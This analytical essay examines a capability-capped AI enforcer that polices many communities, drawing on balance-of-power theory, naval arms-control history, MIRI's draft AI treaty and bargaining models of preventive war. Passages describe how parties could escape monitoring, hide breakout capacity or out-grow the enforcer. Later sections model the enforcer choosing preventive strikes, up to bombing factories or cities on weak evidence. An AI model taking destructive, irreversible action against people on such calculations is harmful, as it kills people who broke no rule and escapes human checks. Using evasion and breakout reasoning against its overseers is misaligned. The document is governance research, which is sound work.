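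Even where dominance deters a grand coalition, it may not bring peace. Monteiro agrees that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but he counts the United States as at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War. He argues that a dominant state that tries to preserve or extend its position will fight weaker states, while one that disengages leaves the others to fight among themselves. An enforcer could therefore face a long series of small wars over the framework rules without meeting a coalition strong enough to overthrow it.

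Some states need no allies to keep the superpower out. Monteiro classes a state as a major power if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, and he includes North Korea and Pakistan because they have nuclear weapons. An essay published by the Cato Institute similarly argues that a state can be one of the system's poles even if crude measures of economic and military output suggest it is too weak, because geography and nuclear weapons matter too. A strong enough deterrent could likewise keep the enforcer from rescuing people whom a community holds captive.

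All this evidence comes from a world without a government. Monteiro distinguishes a superpower, which other states can often defy, from a hegemon, which controls how all other states behave abroad, and he says his theory doesn't apply to hegemons. An enforcer that can reliably prevent every conquest is closer to a hegemon. The comparison with the United States fits better later, when the communities have grown enough to defy the enforcer on some matters but not to replace it.

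### Britain's two-power standard

Designers could set the cap against a possible coalition instead of the strongest single community. Britain did this with its navy. Under the two-power standard, which the government adopted with the Naval Defence Act of 1889, the Royal Navy was to be at least as strong as the next two largest navies combined. At the time those belonged to France and Russia, and the Act paid for ten new battleships. Writing C₁ and C₂ for the capabilities of the two strongest communities, the same rule for an enforcer would be

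E ≥ k × (C₁ + C₂)

The enforcer in the example starts out strong enough to match thirty members of the community combined. If each member's capability grows by 3 per cent a year, after 90 years the enforcer can no longer match even two of them combined.

Britain could keep up only by building more ships whenever its rivals did. France and Russia completed an alliance in 1894, forming the coalition that the standard was meant to counter. Then Germany, the United States and Japan built large navies, and matching any two of them became very expensive. Britain turned to diplomacy, allying with Japan in 1902 and settling its main colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. By 1912 the Admiralty was planning against Germany alone and aimed for a 60 per cent lead in dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship.

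A capped enforcer can't copy Britain's shipbuilding, but it might copy the diplomacy. If it settles a dispute between a large community and its neighbours before either side blames the enforcer, it has one fewer potential rebel. But it can't win allies by overlooking their breaches and still enforce the rules. The two-power standard suited Britain because a handful of states owned nearly all the world's battleships, but it couldn't have protected an enforcer against eight small communities acting together.

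### Leaving the enforcer's reach

Communities that don't want to fight the enforcer can try to escape it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* says a dominant institution may have to prevent unauthorised space travel to keep emigrants from becoming rivals. The group that leaves can be tiny. Suppose a ship carries a thousandth of one community's capability to a star that the enforcer doesn't watch, and the settlement there grows uninspected at 10 per cent a year. After about 103 years, its capability matches the enforcer's, at 30.

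Distance makes such a settlement hard to deal with once it exists. If the star is 50 light years away and the settlement grows at 3 per cent a year, it is already 4.5 times as capable as it looks, because the light reaching the enforcer left 50 years ago. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light would take another century to get there, and by then the settlement would be 90 times as capable as it looked when the fleet set out.

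The emigrants could cause trouble for the enforcer without coming back. They could radio weapon designs past a blockade to their former neighbours, or time a demonstration of force to draw the enforcer's ships away from a revolt. Outside help has decided revolts before, even against the leading sea power. In 1781 a French fleet kept the Royal Navy from relieving the British army at Yorktown. That army's surrender to the American rebels and their French allies effectively settled the war.

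Preventing escape from the enforcer is in tension with guaranteeing the right to leave. The two are formally compatible, because a person can move from one community to another while staying within the enforcer's reach. But a group that wants to live under no enforcer at all has nowhere to go, and may reasonably describe the whole framework as a community it isn't allowed to leave. If the designers let such groups go, they allow an unpoliced rival to grow, but if they refuse, they give peaceful people a reason to join a revolt.

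Forethought notes that escape probably wouldn't be dangerous if the institution had already sent out its own wave of colonisation and controlled all accessible resources in space, since the emigrants would have nowhere to grow. A capped enforcer may not be able to do this. A ceiling on its resources could forbid it to hold so much territory, and putting a copy on every probe spreads it thinly unless each copy can build up its strength on arrival.

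Suppose the 100 communities and the enforcer's capability of 30 are divided equally among ten star systems. Each system has ten communities and a detachment with a capability of 3. The enforcer's other 27 units would take decades to arrive, so three communities can match the local detachment at the start, and after two doublings one community can defeat it alone. A system that breaks free becomes an unpoliced settlement, which the ban on departures was supposed to prevent.

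### Powers that were never inside

The enforcer may also meet parties that never belonged to the framework, such as states that refused to join or emigrants who left before it began. A more remote possibility is an alien civilisation, which Forethought treats as the main exception to its claim that a dominant institution could keep control. Humans could not have watched or restrained such a civilisation while it was weak, so it might already be stronger than humans at first contact.

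What happened next would depend on the offence-defence balance. If nobody could threaten territory that someone else occupied, each side could keep what it had. If invasion or destruction were feasible, Forethought finds the outcome hard to predict. The second case is worse for a capped enforcer than for an uncapped institution, because the enforcer's designers would have set its capability limit by studying the communities they knew. Those communities might choose to defend the enforcer. If they did, their growth, which had threatened it until then, would be its best protection.

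The danger from other civilisations is probably far off. According to the models Forethought relies on, humans are unlikely to see one for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies permanently out of reach. If a single institution controls such a group of galaxies by then, no outsider will ever be able to reach it.

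## Capping the communities as well

The most direct way to stop communities from overtaking a capped enforcer is to cap them too. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* briefly mentions this possibility. A dominant institution might rely on a less effective form of AI, perhaps because that AI's goals are more stable, and better AI systems elsewhere would then threaten it. The institution might have to watch everyone closely enough to hold technology down to its own level. The paper considers it fairly likely that this wouldn't be necessary, but the institution it describes is free to improve its AI. Because a capped enforcer has a fixed ceiling, it would normally face the situation that the paper treats as an exception.

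A symmetric cap, which binds the communities as well as the enforcer, would make the enforcer easier to build safely. Forethought points out that if an institution can keep unaligned AI out of use, its own systems don't have to compete with that AI. Designers can then use slow and expensive methods to make those systems trustworthy.

### Four kinds of cap

The simplest version is an equal ceiling, under which no community may exceed the enforcer's limit. This is enough for any rule whose required margin, k, is 1 or less, if communities act alone. For a rule with a k of 10, the enforcer would have a tenth of the capability it needs. Coalitions are a problem even for the easier rules, since two communities at the ceiling together have twice the enforcer's capability.

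A fixed ratio caps each community at some fraction of the enforcer's level. If the fraction is one fiftieth and k is 1, it takes 50 communities to match the enforcer. The designers can set the fraction based on the largest coalition they fear. But protecting against a coalition of a thousand communities would leave each one policed by an enforcer a thousand times stronger than itself, and the cap on the enforcer was meant to avoid that sort of power.

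Both versions need a definition of what counts as one community. If the limit applies to each community, a large one can split into ten that all take orders from the same people. If it applies per person, the most populous community may be stronger than the enforcer. If it applies to the intelligence of each AI system, a community can still build as many systems as it likes.

A third option is to cap growth rates. A community growing at 1 per cent a year would take about 690 years to use up an enforcer's thousandfold lead, compared with 230 years at 3 per cent. The cap only delays the point at which the community overtakes the enforcer, but if the enforcer can learn, slower change also gives it more time to understand each invention. Compliance is hard to check, because estimates of a whole economy's growth are often wrong by more than half a percentage point. A community that grew by 1.5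 per cent a year while reporting 1 per cent would be about 65 per cent larger than it claimed after a century.

The least restrictive option is to ban a few dangerous technologies and leave everything else alone. It works best where there is a chokepoint. However, the list can include only dangers that somebody has thought of, and the communities' ordinary growth still reduces the enforcer's lead in enforcing every other rule.

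All four kinds of cap also leave the communities weaker against anyone outside the framework. Forethought gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave the government a strong reason to take up guns again.

### Catching a cheat in time

A cap is one more rule that the enforcer has to enforce. If a community secretly starts to exceed it, the enforcer has to notice and act before the community becomes too strong to stop. The cap therefore holds only if

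detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout is a fast move from apparent compliance to a capability that defeats enforcement. Breakout time is the time a community takes to cross the danger level if it cheats as fast as it can. It depends on how far below that level the cap holds the community and how quickly the community can grow once it stops complying.

Suppose the enforcer has a capability of 100 and k is one half, so a community needs 200 to break the rule. These figures are illustrative:

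| Permitted capability | Growth needed to reach 200 | Breakout time if capability doubles every six months | Breakout time if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (equal ceiling) | 2-fold | 6 months | 1 month |
| 25 | 8-fold | 18 months | 3 months |
| 6.25 | 32-fold | 30 months | 5 months |

If the enforcer inspects every community once a year and takes three months to respond, a community that starts cheating the day after an inspection has 15 months. With six-month doublings, the equal ceiling fails this test and the two lower caps pass. With monthly doublings, all three fail.

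Inspections can also miss cheating. A community capped at 6.25 faces two inspections that could catch it in time, and if each has an even chance of noticing the cheating, the community escapes both with a probability of one in four. The cap has to count what a community could mobilise as well as the weapons it already has.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this kind of test to a pause in AI development by two rival countries. The follower starts six months behind the leader, and both stop advancing. If the follower secretly resumed work at once, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. But both countries keep installing computer chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. By month 24, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months, although the gap in capability hasn't changed.

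In Gan's model, a shorter catch-up time means the countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The pause in *AI 2040* is supposed to last five years. Gan's inputs are illustrative and come partly from that scenario, so the dates are not forecasts.

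A community can obey a cap on what its AI systems can do while building up the means to exceed the cap quickly. This mechanism matters more for a framework than the dates do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates how much unused capacity helps with a scenario in which computing power quadruples in a year. A lab that starts a year late can then keep up the full-speed research programme with one eighth of its computers instead of half. A cap meant to last therefore has to cover chips, factories and power stations as well as finished AI systems.

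Gan also finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months of progress over its rival to win. Likewise, an equal ceiling holds only if a small lead isn't decisive. If k is 1, any improvement is enough for a community at the ceiling to break the rule.

Capping everyone at a low level makes small violations more serious. Strategists worried about this with nuclear missiles around the time of Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). A side that hides 20 extra missiles gains 2 per cent if each side is allowed 1,000, but has three times its rival's force if each is allowed 10. Similarly, if an enforcer and the communities it polices are all capped very low, a single undeclared factory could decide a conflict between them.

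### A draft agreement on AI

The most detailed proposal for a cap on AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. Human governments would enforce the treaty, but the draft shows how elaborate the arrangements for even a fairly simple cap need to be.

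The draft measures AI training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, and bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods from an approved list. Anyone may carry out smaller runs without approval. The upper limit is deliberately low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have exceeded the limit.

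The draft controls chips so that these limits can be checked. Each country has 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites open to inspection. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft forbids owners to split a cluster to get below the limit. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible at present because very few companies can make them. The chip limit supports the limits on training, since 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

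Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. That might not be a disaster, because the draft's limit leaves a safety margin. If the real danger began at 10^26 FLOP (an invented figure, since nobody knows the true one), the same cluster would need a little over three years to reach it, which gives investigators a reasonable chance of finding it first.

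Once the coalition's Executive Council calls for a special inspection, the suspected country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both countries would also run their own intelligence operations as a check. An AI enforcer with its own right of entry would avoid this veto.

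Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think existing AI systems are useful and are optimistic about monitoring. A framework would face the same choice, since any productive capacity it lets communities keep would shorten its warning of a breakout.

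### Why the draft restricts research

The draft also bans research into better AI chips, training across many scattered computers, and ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Without these bans, the limit on computing power would stop limiting capability. Scher and colleagues say that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the same hardware would do 243 (3^5) times as much, and the hidden cluster that needed three years to become dangerous would need about five days.

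The coalition could keep lowering its limits, and in an emergency the draft allows the coalition's technical head to lower them immediately for up to thirty days. But the limits would eventually reach ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think governments may be unable to monitor and shouldn't.

The threefold figure is uncertain. It comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, whose best estimate was that the computing needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over five years, efficiency would rise about 10,000-fold at the fast end of that range and about 18-fold at the slow end.

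Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, estimates about sixfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the least computing that any model has needed to reach each level, and its author had to choose how much weight to give each level. The table shows how long it would take, without a research ban, for a training run too small to need approval to match one at today's banned limit.

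| Efficiency gain each year | Gain after five years | Time until a 10^22 run matches a 10^24 run today |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 32-fold | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold | 243-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 7,776-fold | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 780 million-fold | 1.1 years |

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on algorithms alone would miss the main cause, but the MIRI draft's definition of AI methods includes the selection and generation of data.

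Small runs may benefit less than these rates imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, may have improved only 20-fold over a decade, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold for AI as a whole. In the same experiments, a single design change, the switch to the transformer, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a problem for any plan to lower the limits gradually, because a large part of the next five years' progress could arrive in one paper.

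Scher and colleagues give sudden jumps as a separate reason for restricting research. They also worry that somebody will find a quite different approach to AI that needs little computing power, which would make a limit measured in FLOP irrelevant from the start. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments can confiscate chips but can't make people forget a method, and Barnett classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

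To check that nobody is doing forbidden research, the draft relies on interviews with scientists, monitoring of their employment, resident auditors, and asylum for whistleblowers. These checks look manageable because few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical.

Communities with advanced AI would remove this advantage. Barnett notes that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, and a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful. The MIRI draft is meant to stop progress before such systems exist. If a framework capped its communities later, inspectors would have to find out what large numbers of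 AI systems were working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 tried to cap rival navies at fixed ratios. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Britain, which had once insisted on matching the next two navies combined, accepted equality with the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what the parties already have, because the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships.

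The negotiators were in effect arguing about k. Japanese planners estimated that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defender's. With 70 per cent of the American tonnage, Japan would face a fleet 1.43 times the size of its own and could expect to hold out, but with 60 per cent it would face one 1.67 times the size. Japan asked for 70 per cent and settled for 60, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, which raised the margin an attacker needed.

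The limits on battleships worked for more than a decade. The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships were few, took years to build and were hard to hide. The major navies competed in cruisers instead. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could build, and the navies were soon building cruisers up to the maximum size. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but by then they had been competing in cruisers for most of a decade. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were also well over their permitted weight.

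Communities under a cap would have the same reason to put their effort into whatever it didn't cover. If the cap limited warships, they could get better at breaking into computers. The enforcer would then have to notice the shift and extend the cap before the new capability mattered.

Many Japanese naval officers had resented the lower ratio from the beginning, and in December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required for withdrawal. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's maximum size, and kept its true dimensions secret.

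An enforcer could refuse to let any community withdraw, but the treaty would still have another weakness, because a fixed ratio preserves the balance of power from the day of signing. A community that has since become richer, or expects to, will see the ratio as a way of keeping it down, and will also be the one best able to break out.

### When inspection reveals too much

Battleships were unusually easy to limit because a rival could count them without learning how to sink them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that most weapons are harder to limit. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it makes either side easier to attack, and often no amount of monitoring does both. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War,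 in great-power arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

For example, a community might hide its defensive missiles in mobile launchers. An inspector can confirm that there are only fifty by visiting all of them, but anyone who obtains the inspector's report knows where to strike. The community might therefore refuse the visit even if it has only fifty.

The same problem appears in plans to limit AI. Barnett expects that states may not want to open military data centres or secret research programmes to foreign inspectors, whether or not anything forbidden is going on inside. To reassure them, the MIRI draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it relaxes human inspection at some of the places where a government would be most likely to hide a violation. Gan's model counts the money spent on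 monitoring but not the risk to security, so real agreements may be harder to sustain than it suggests.

An AI enforcer might do better than human inspectors because it could visit every launcher, report only whether the total was within the limit, and then delete what it had seen. Cryptographers have developed zero-knowledge proofs, a kind of interactive proof that convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A community could use one to show that a declared computation stayed within its limit, but not to show that it has no undeclared computers, so someone would still have to search for those.

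The communities would also have to trust the enforcer with knowledge of everyone's defences. Anyone who captured the enforcer would gain that knowledge, and the communities would have lost much of their ability to resist. A capped enforcer may be no better at keeping secrets than the communities are at stealing them. Designers could reduce the danger by having a different copy of the enforcer inspect each community and share only its verdicts, but then no copy could spot a plot spread across ten communities.

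### What a permanent cap would cost

A cap low enough to keep an enforcer in charge could deprive the communities of most of what they would otherwise have achieved. If the limit were ten times their present capability, they would reach it in 77 years at 3 per cent annual growth. Without the cap, two centuries later they would be about 400 times richer than when they reached that limit. They would lose some luxuries, but also treatments for diseases that would go on killing people. The MIRI draft would limit such losses by permitting specialised AI for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other uses that don't advance general capabilities. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of beneficial AI among its drawbacks.

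The cap could also leave civilisation exposed to natural disasters. Forethought thinks a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years while its technology stood still, but that if progress stopped too early, it might never be able to leave before Earth becomes uninhabitable. Complex life on Earth has perhaps one or two billion years left, but an asteroid or supervolcano could destroy civilisation much sooner. By one estimate that Forethought cites, natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so this century. If people never became better at surviving them, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be about 63 per cent. A limit that allowed asteroid defences and settlements on other planets would avoid much of this risk, but both need powerful rockets and energy sources that can also serve as weapons.

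The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. He does so because a mature civilisation could support vastly more good lives than exist today. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he used the same reasoning to argue that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. On this view, even a very long cap can be worthwhile if it makes the future safer and eventually ends, but a permanent cap would prevent most of the good lives that safety was meant to make possible.

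People who don't share Bostrom's utilitarianism may find a permanent cap less terrible. A community that has stopped becoming more powerful can still write music, settle old injustices, raise children and change its mind about how to live. Many communities might never want more than a generous cap allows.

The burden would fall mostly on communities that want to become more capable. For a community devoted to improving its members' minds and building ever more capable ones, that growth is the point of living there. The limit would force such a community to give up its way of life, while a monastery under the same limit could keep its own. Members couldn't escape by moving, because the limit applies everywhere. They could accuse the designers of acting like Nozick's imperialistic utopians. The designers could reply that the community's growth endangers everyone else's freedom. That reply is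 convincing only if no milder measure, such as limits on weapons and the hardware behind them, would keep the other communities safe.

### Why communities might prefer it

Despite these costs, many communities might choose an equal cap over an enforcer that grows with them. Each gives up the same freedom and gets the same assurance about its neighbours. In Gan's model, a country that restrains itself alone is exposed to its rival, but if both stop, both gain, because the risk of catastrophe falls and their relative positions stay the same. A community that fears its neighbour's next invention more than it values its own has a similar reason to agree to a cap.

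An equal cap would also make the enforcer easier to trust. To keep a constant lead over communities growing at 3 per cent a year, an uncapped enforcer would have to become a thousand times more capable in 230 years. The communities would be no more dominated than at the start, but they would have to trust every upgrade to preserve the enforcer's goals. Under an equal cap, they could study the same enforcer for those 230 years and correct faults as they found them.

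This advantage is smaller than it looks if enforcing the cap requires inspectors in every laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring their draft proposes, though they think a race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. A community choosing between the two systems would have to weigh a weaker enforcer that examines its research against a stronger one that might only need to guard its borders.

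Equality would also be hard to define fairly. If a framework set an equal ceiling when one community was already near it and another had a hundredth of that capability, the second would need another 150 years to catch up, growing at 3 per cent a year. A lower ceiling would shorten the wait, but the leading community would have to dismantle part of what it had built, as the naval powers did in 1922. It might accept that if it expected others to catch up soon, but it would have much less reason to sign if it was confident of staying ahead.

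## Acting before the community overtakes

Some communities will refuse a cap, and others will sign one while planning to break it. An enforcer that sees it is being overtaken is still the stronger side, so it could use force while force still works. The numerical case for doing so is surprisingly strong. But communities that foresee an attack will prepare for it, and people who have broken no rule have a good claim to be left alone.

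### Preemptive and preventive action

Preemptive action, in the strict sense, is aimed at a breach that is about to happen. For example, the enforcer disables an invasion fleet in dock when it is fuelled and its crews are aboard. Preventive action is aimed at a breach that may come decades later or never. If the community has no fleet but in thirty years could build one that the enforcer couldn't stop, breaking up its shipyards now would be preventive. Many writers use "preemptive" for both, which hides a large difference in evidence, because the enforcer can observe the fuelled fleet but can only forecast the later one.

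While an enforcer is still more capable than the community it polices, it can wait until an attack is visibly being prepared before it acts. Once it has lost that lead, detecting the preparations doesn't help. A capped enforcer that wants to avoid being outmatched therefore has to consider preventive action, although not all of it is violent.

| Measure | Example | Harm if the suspicion was wrong |
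|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Auditors visit a laboratory | Lost privacy, perhaps leaked secrets |
| Ordered pause | A project stops until the enforcer has examined it | Delay |
| Slowed growth | The enforcer rations energy or launch permits | Years of lost income and medicine |
| Seizure | The enforcer takes computer chips or weapons material | Lost use of property, which the enforcer can return |
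| Disabling | The enforcer sabotages a shipyard | Repair costs, perhaps some deaths |
| Destruction | The enforcer bombs a factory or a city | Deaths |

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is related to the draft agreement on AI, relies mainly on the mild measures. For example, an international agency could order a pause in an AI training run if its monitoring found worrying capabilities. The draft also sets up a process for settling disputes, so that members seldom need what it calls "Protective Actions".

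### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his answers starts with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. An effective sheriff could enforce the peace, but without one, neither can trust the other's promise. In the framework, the enforcer is the sheriff, but it has no higher authority over it, so an enforcer and a community that is about to outgrow it are in the same position as the gunslingers.

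Fearon calls this a commitment problem. A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength, because nobody will be able to hold it to the promise then. War can follow even if both sides agree about who is stronger and neither enjoys fighting. The declining side may attack because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

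A simple version of Fearon's model shows when that fear is enough. Let 1 stand for a year in which the enforcer gets everything it wants, with every rule kept. The winner of a fight gets 1 every year for ever. The enforcer wins with probability p if it fights this year, and with probability q if it fights in any later year. It discounts the future by a factor d, so next year's 1 is worth only d today, and fighting costs it c. A flow of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/(1 − d), so striking now is worth

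p/(1 − d) − c

If the enforcer waits, the best it can hope for this year is full compliance, worth 1. From next year the community will use its new strength to bargain, and will concede only enough to keep the enforcer from fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d × (q/(1 − d) − c)

If d = 0.9, c = 1 and p = 0.9, striking is worth 8. When q is 0.5, waiting is worth 4.6, so the enforcer strikes. When q is 0.88, waiting is worth 8.02, so the enforcer barely prefers to wait. With these numbers, the enforcer strikes if waiting would lower its chance of winning by a little over two percentage points.

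Both sides could do better by making a deal than by fighting. Suppose q is 0.5 and the community promises to give the enforcer 85 per cent of what it wants every year. That is worth 8.5 to the enforcer, against 8 from striking. The community keeps 1.5, while a fight it has only a 10 per cent chance of winning is worth at most 1. But next year a fight will be worth only 4 to the enforcer, so the community could cut its compliance from 85 per cent to 40 per cent without provoking a fight. The enforcer can work this out today, so it can't rely on the promise.

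*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that fighting follows when power shifts rapidly enough that the change from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, an enforcer whose chance of winning fell by one percentage point a year would wait every year, and after forty years its chance would be down to 50 per cent. So a purely calculating enforcer might let a steadily growing community overtake it, and attack only when it saw a sudden jump coming, such as a breakout from a cap. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, where the jump could be very large, and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it.

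The enforcer in the example is quick to strike partly because it gives up only one year's worth of a permanent prize by fighting. Powell assumes instead that fighting permanently destroys a share of the prize. If that share is a fifth, a very patient enforcer strikes only when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Seizing a shipment of chips is closer to the fight in the example, while bombing a habitat is closer to the one Powell assumes.

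Powell also describes a reason to attack that needs no shift in power. Deterring an enemy uses resources every year, and the total may exceed the expected loss from fighting to remove the threat. Suppose watching one community permanently uses 0.3 a year, or 3 in total at d = 0.9. A fight uses 1 and carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, which adds an expected loss of 1. Fighting then takes 2 in total, less than the 3 for watching. The problem gets worse over time for a capped enforcer, because it has more to watch each year but no more capacity to watch it.

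It is unclear how often real leaders reason this way. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. As *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, statistical tests are harder because they need a measure of what leaders expected as well as what happened.

### Hiding, dispersing and hurrying

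A community can make the same calculation as the enforcer. If it expects to be attacked for growing, it has reason to move its laboratories underground, spread its factories over many sites and get through the dangerous period as fast as possible. Each of these makes an attack more likely. In the worked example, a community gaining one point a year was safe, but one that rushes to gain forty points in a year creates the sudden shift that makes an attack worthwhile for the enforcer.

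The enforcer may also attack first. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins three times out of four, and fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake. Each side can then expect 0.6 of the total from a surprise attack and will accept no less from peace, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often rules out peace by itself. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not think this advantage alone made war inevitable. He thinks it mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

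Secrecy may matter more than any of this. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, distinguish between power gained through economic growth and power gained by deciding to arm. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from arming, and that these cause no war if everyone can see the decision. Arms take time to build, and David Lake, discussing the model on the blog Duck of Minerva, notes that this delay gives a rival time to launch a preventive war. A state that knows its rival is watching therefore doesn't start to arm.

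When a weapons programme might go undetected, a state may be tempted to finish it in secret and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of Iran, which has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful but would say the same if it were not. Debs and Monteiro's main case is Iraq in 2003, which the United States invaded over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

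The worked example shows how little evidence can lead the enforcer to attack. Suppose it sees a large building going up. If the building is a weapons plant, q will be 0.5 and waiting is worth 4.6. If it is a hospital, the enforcer's chance of winning stays at 0.9 and waiting is worth 8.2. Striking is worth 8 either way, so the enforcer attacks whenever it thinks the chance of a weapons plant is above about 6 per cent. If it attacks buildings that each have a 10 per cent chance of being weapons plants, nine of every ten it destroys are hospitals. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit states that aren't arming.

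Openness would prevent most of these mistakes, but it doesn't help a community whose ordinary growth is the threat. Even complete openness would only show the enforcer when it will be overtaken. The community could avoid attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon notes that rising states have an incentive to do this, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Under that practice, powers that gained territory let others gain too.

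Mild restrictions may help an enforcer tell dangerous communities from harmless ones. If good behaviour earned complete trust, a community planning conquest would behave perfectly until it was ready. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that keeps up limited containment, short of war, whatever the rising state does. A hostile rising state therefore gains less by faking friendliness, so friendly behaviour is better evidence of friendly aims. That evidence can be strong enough to avert a preventive war even when the power shift is large.

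### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear facilities are the closest thing to a track record for preventive force. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks carried out between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only slightly, and wartime attacks were less effective still because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the critical sites were. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some Iraqi facilities escaped damage in the 1991 Gulf War partly because the United States didn't know about them.

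Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981 is the most debated case. Its defenders credit it with keeping Iraq from getting the bomb before 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed Iraq substantially, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. The programme was grossly inefficient, and ten years later Iraq was still on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

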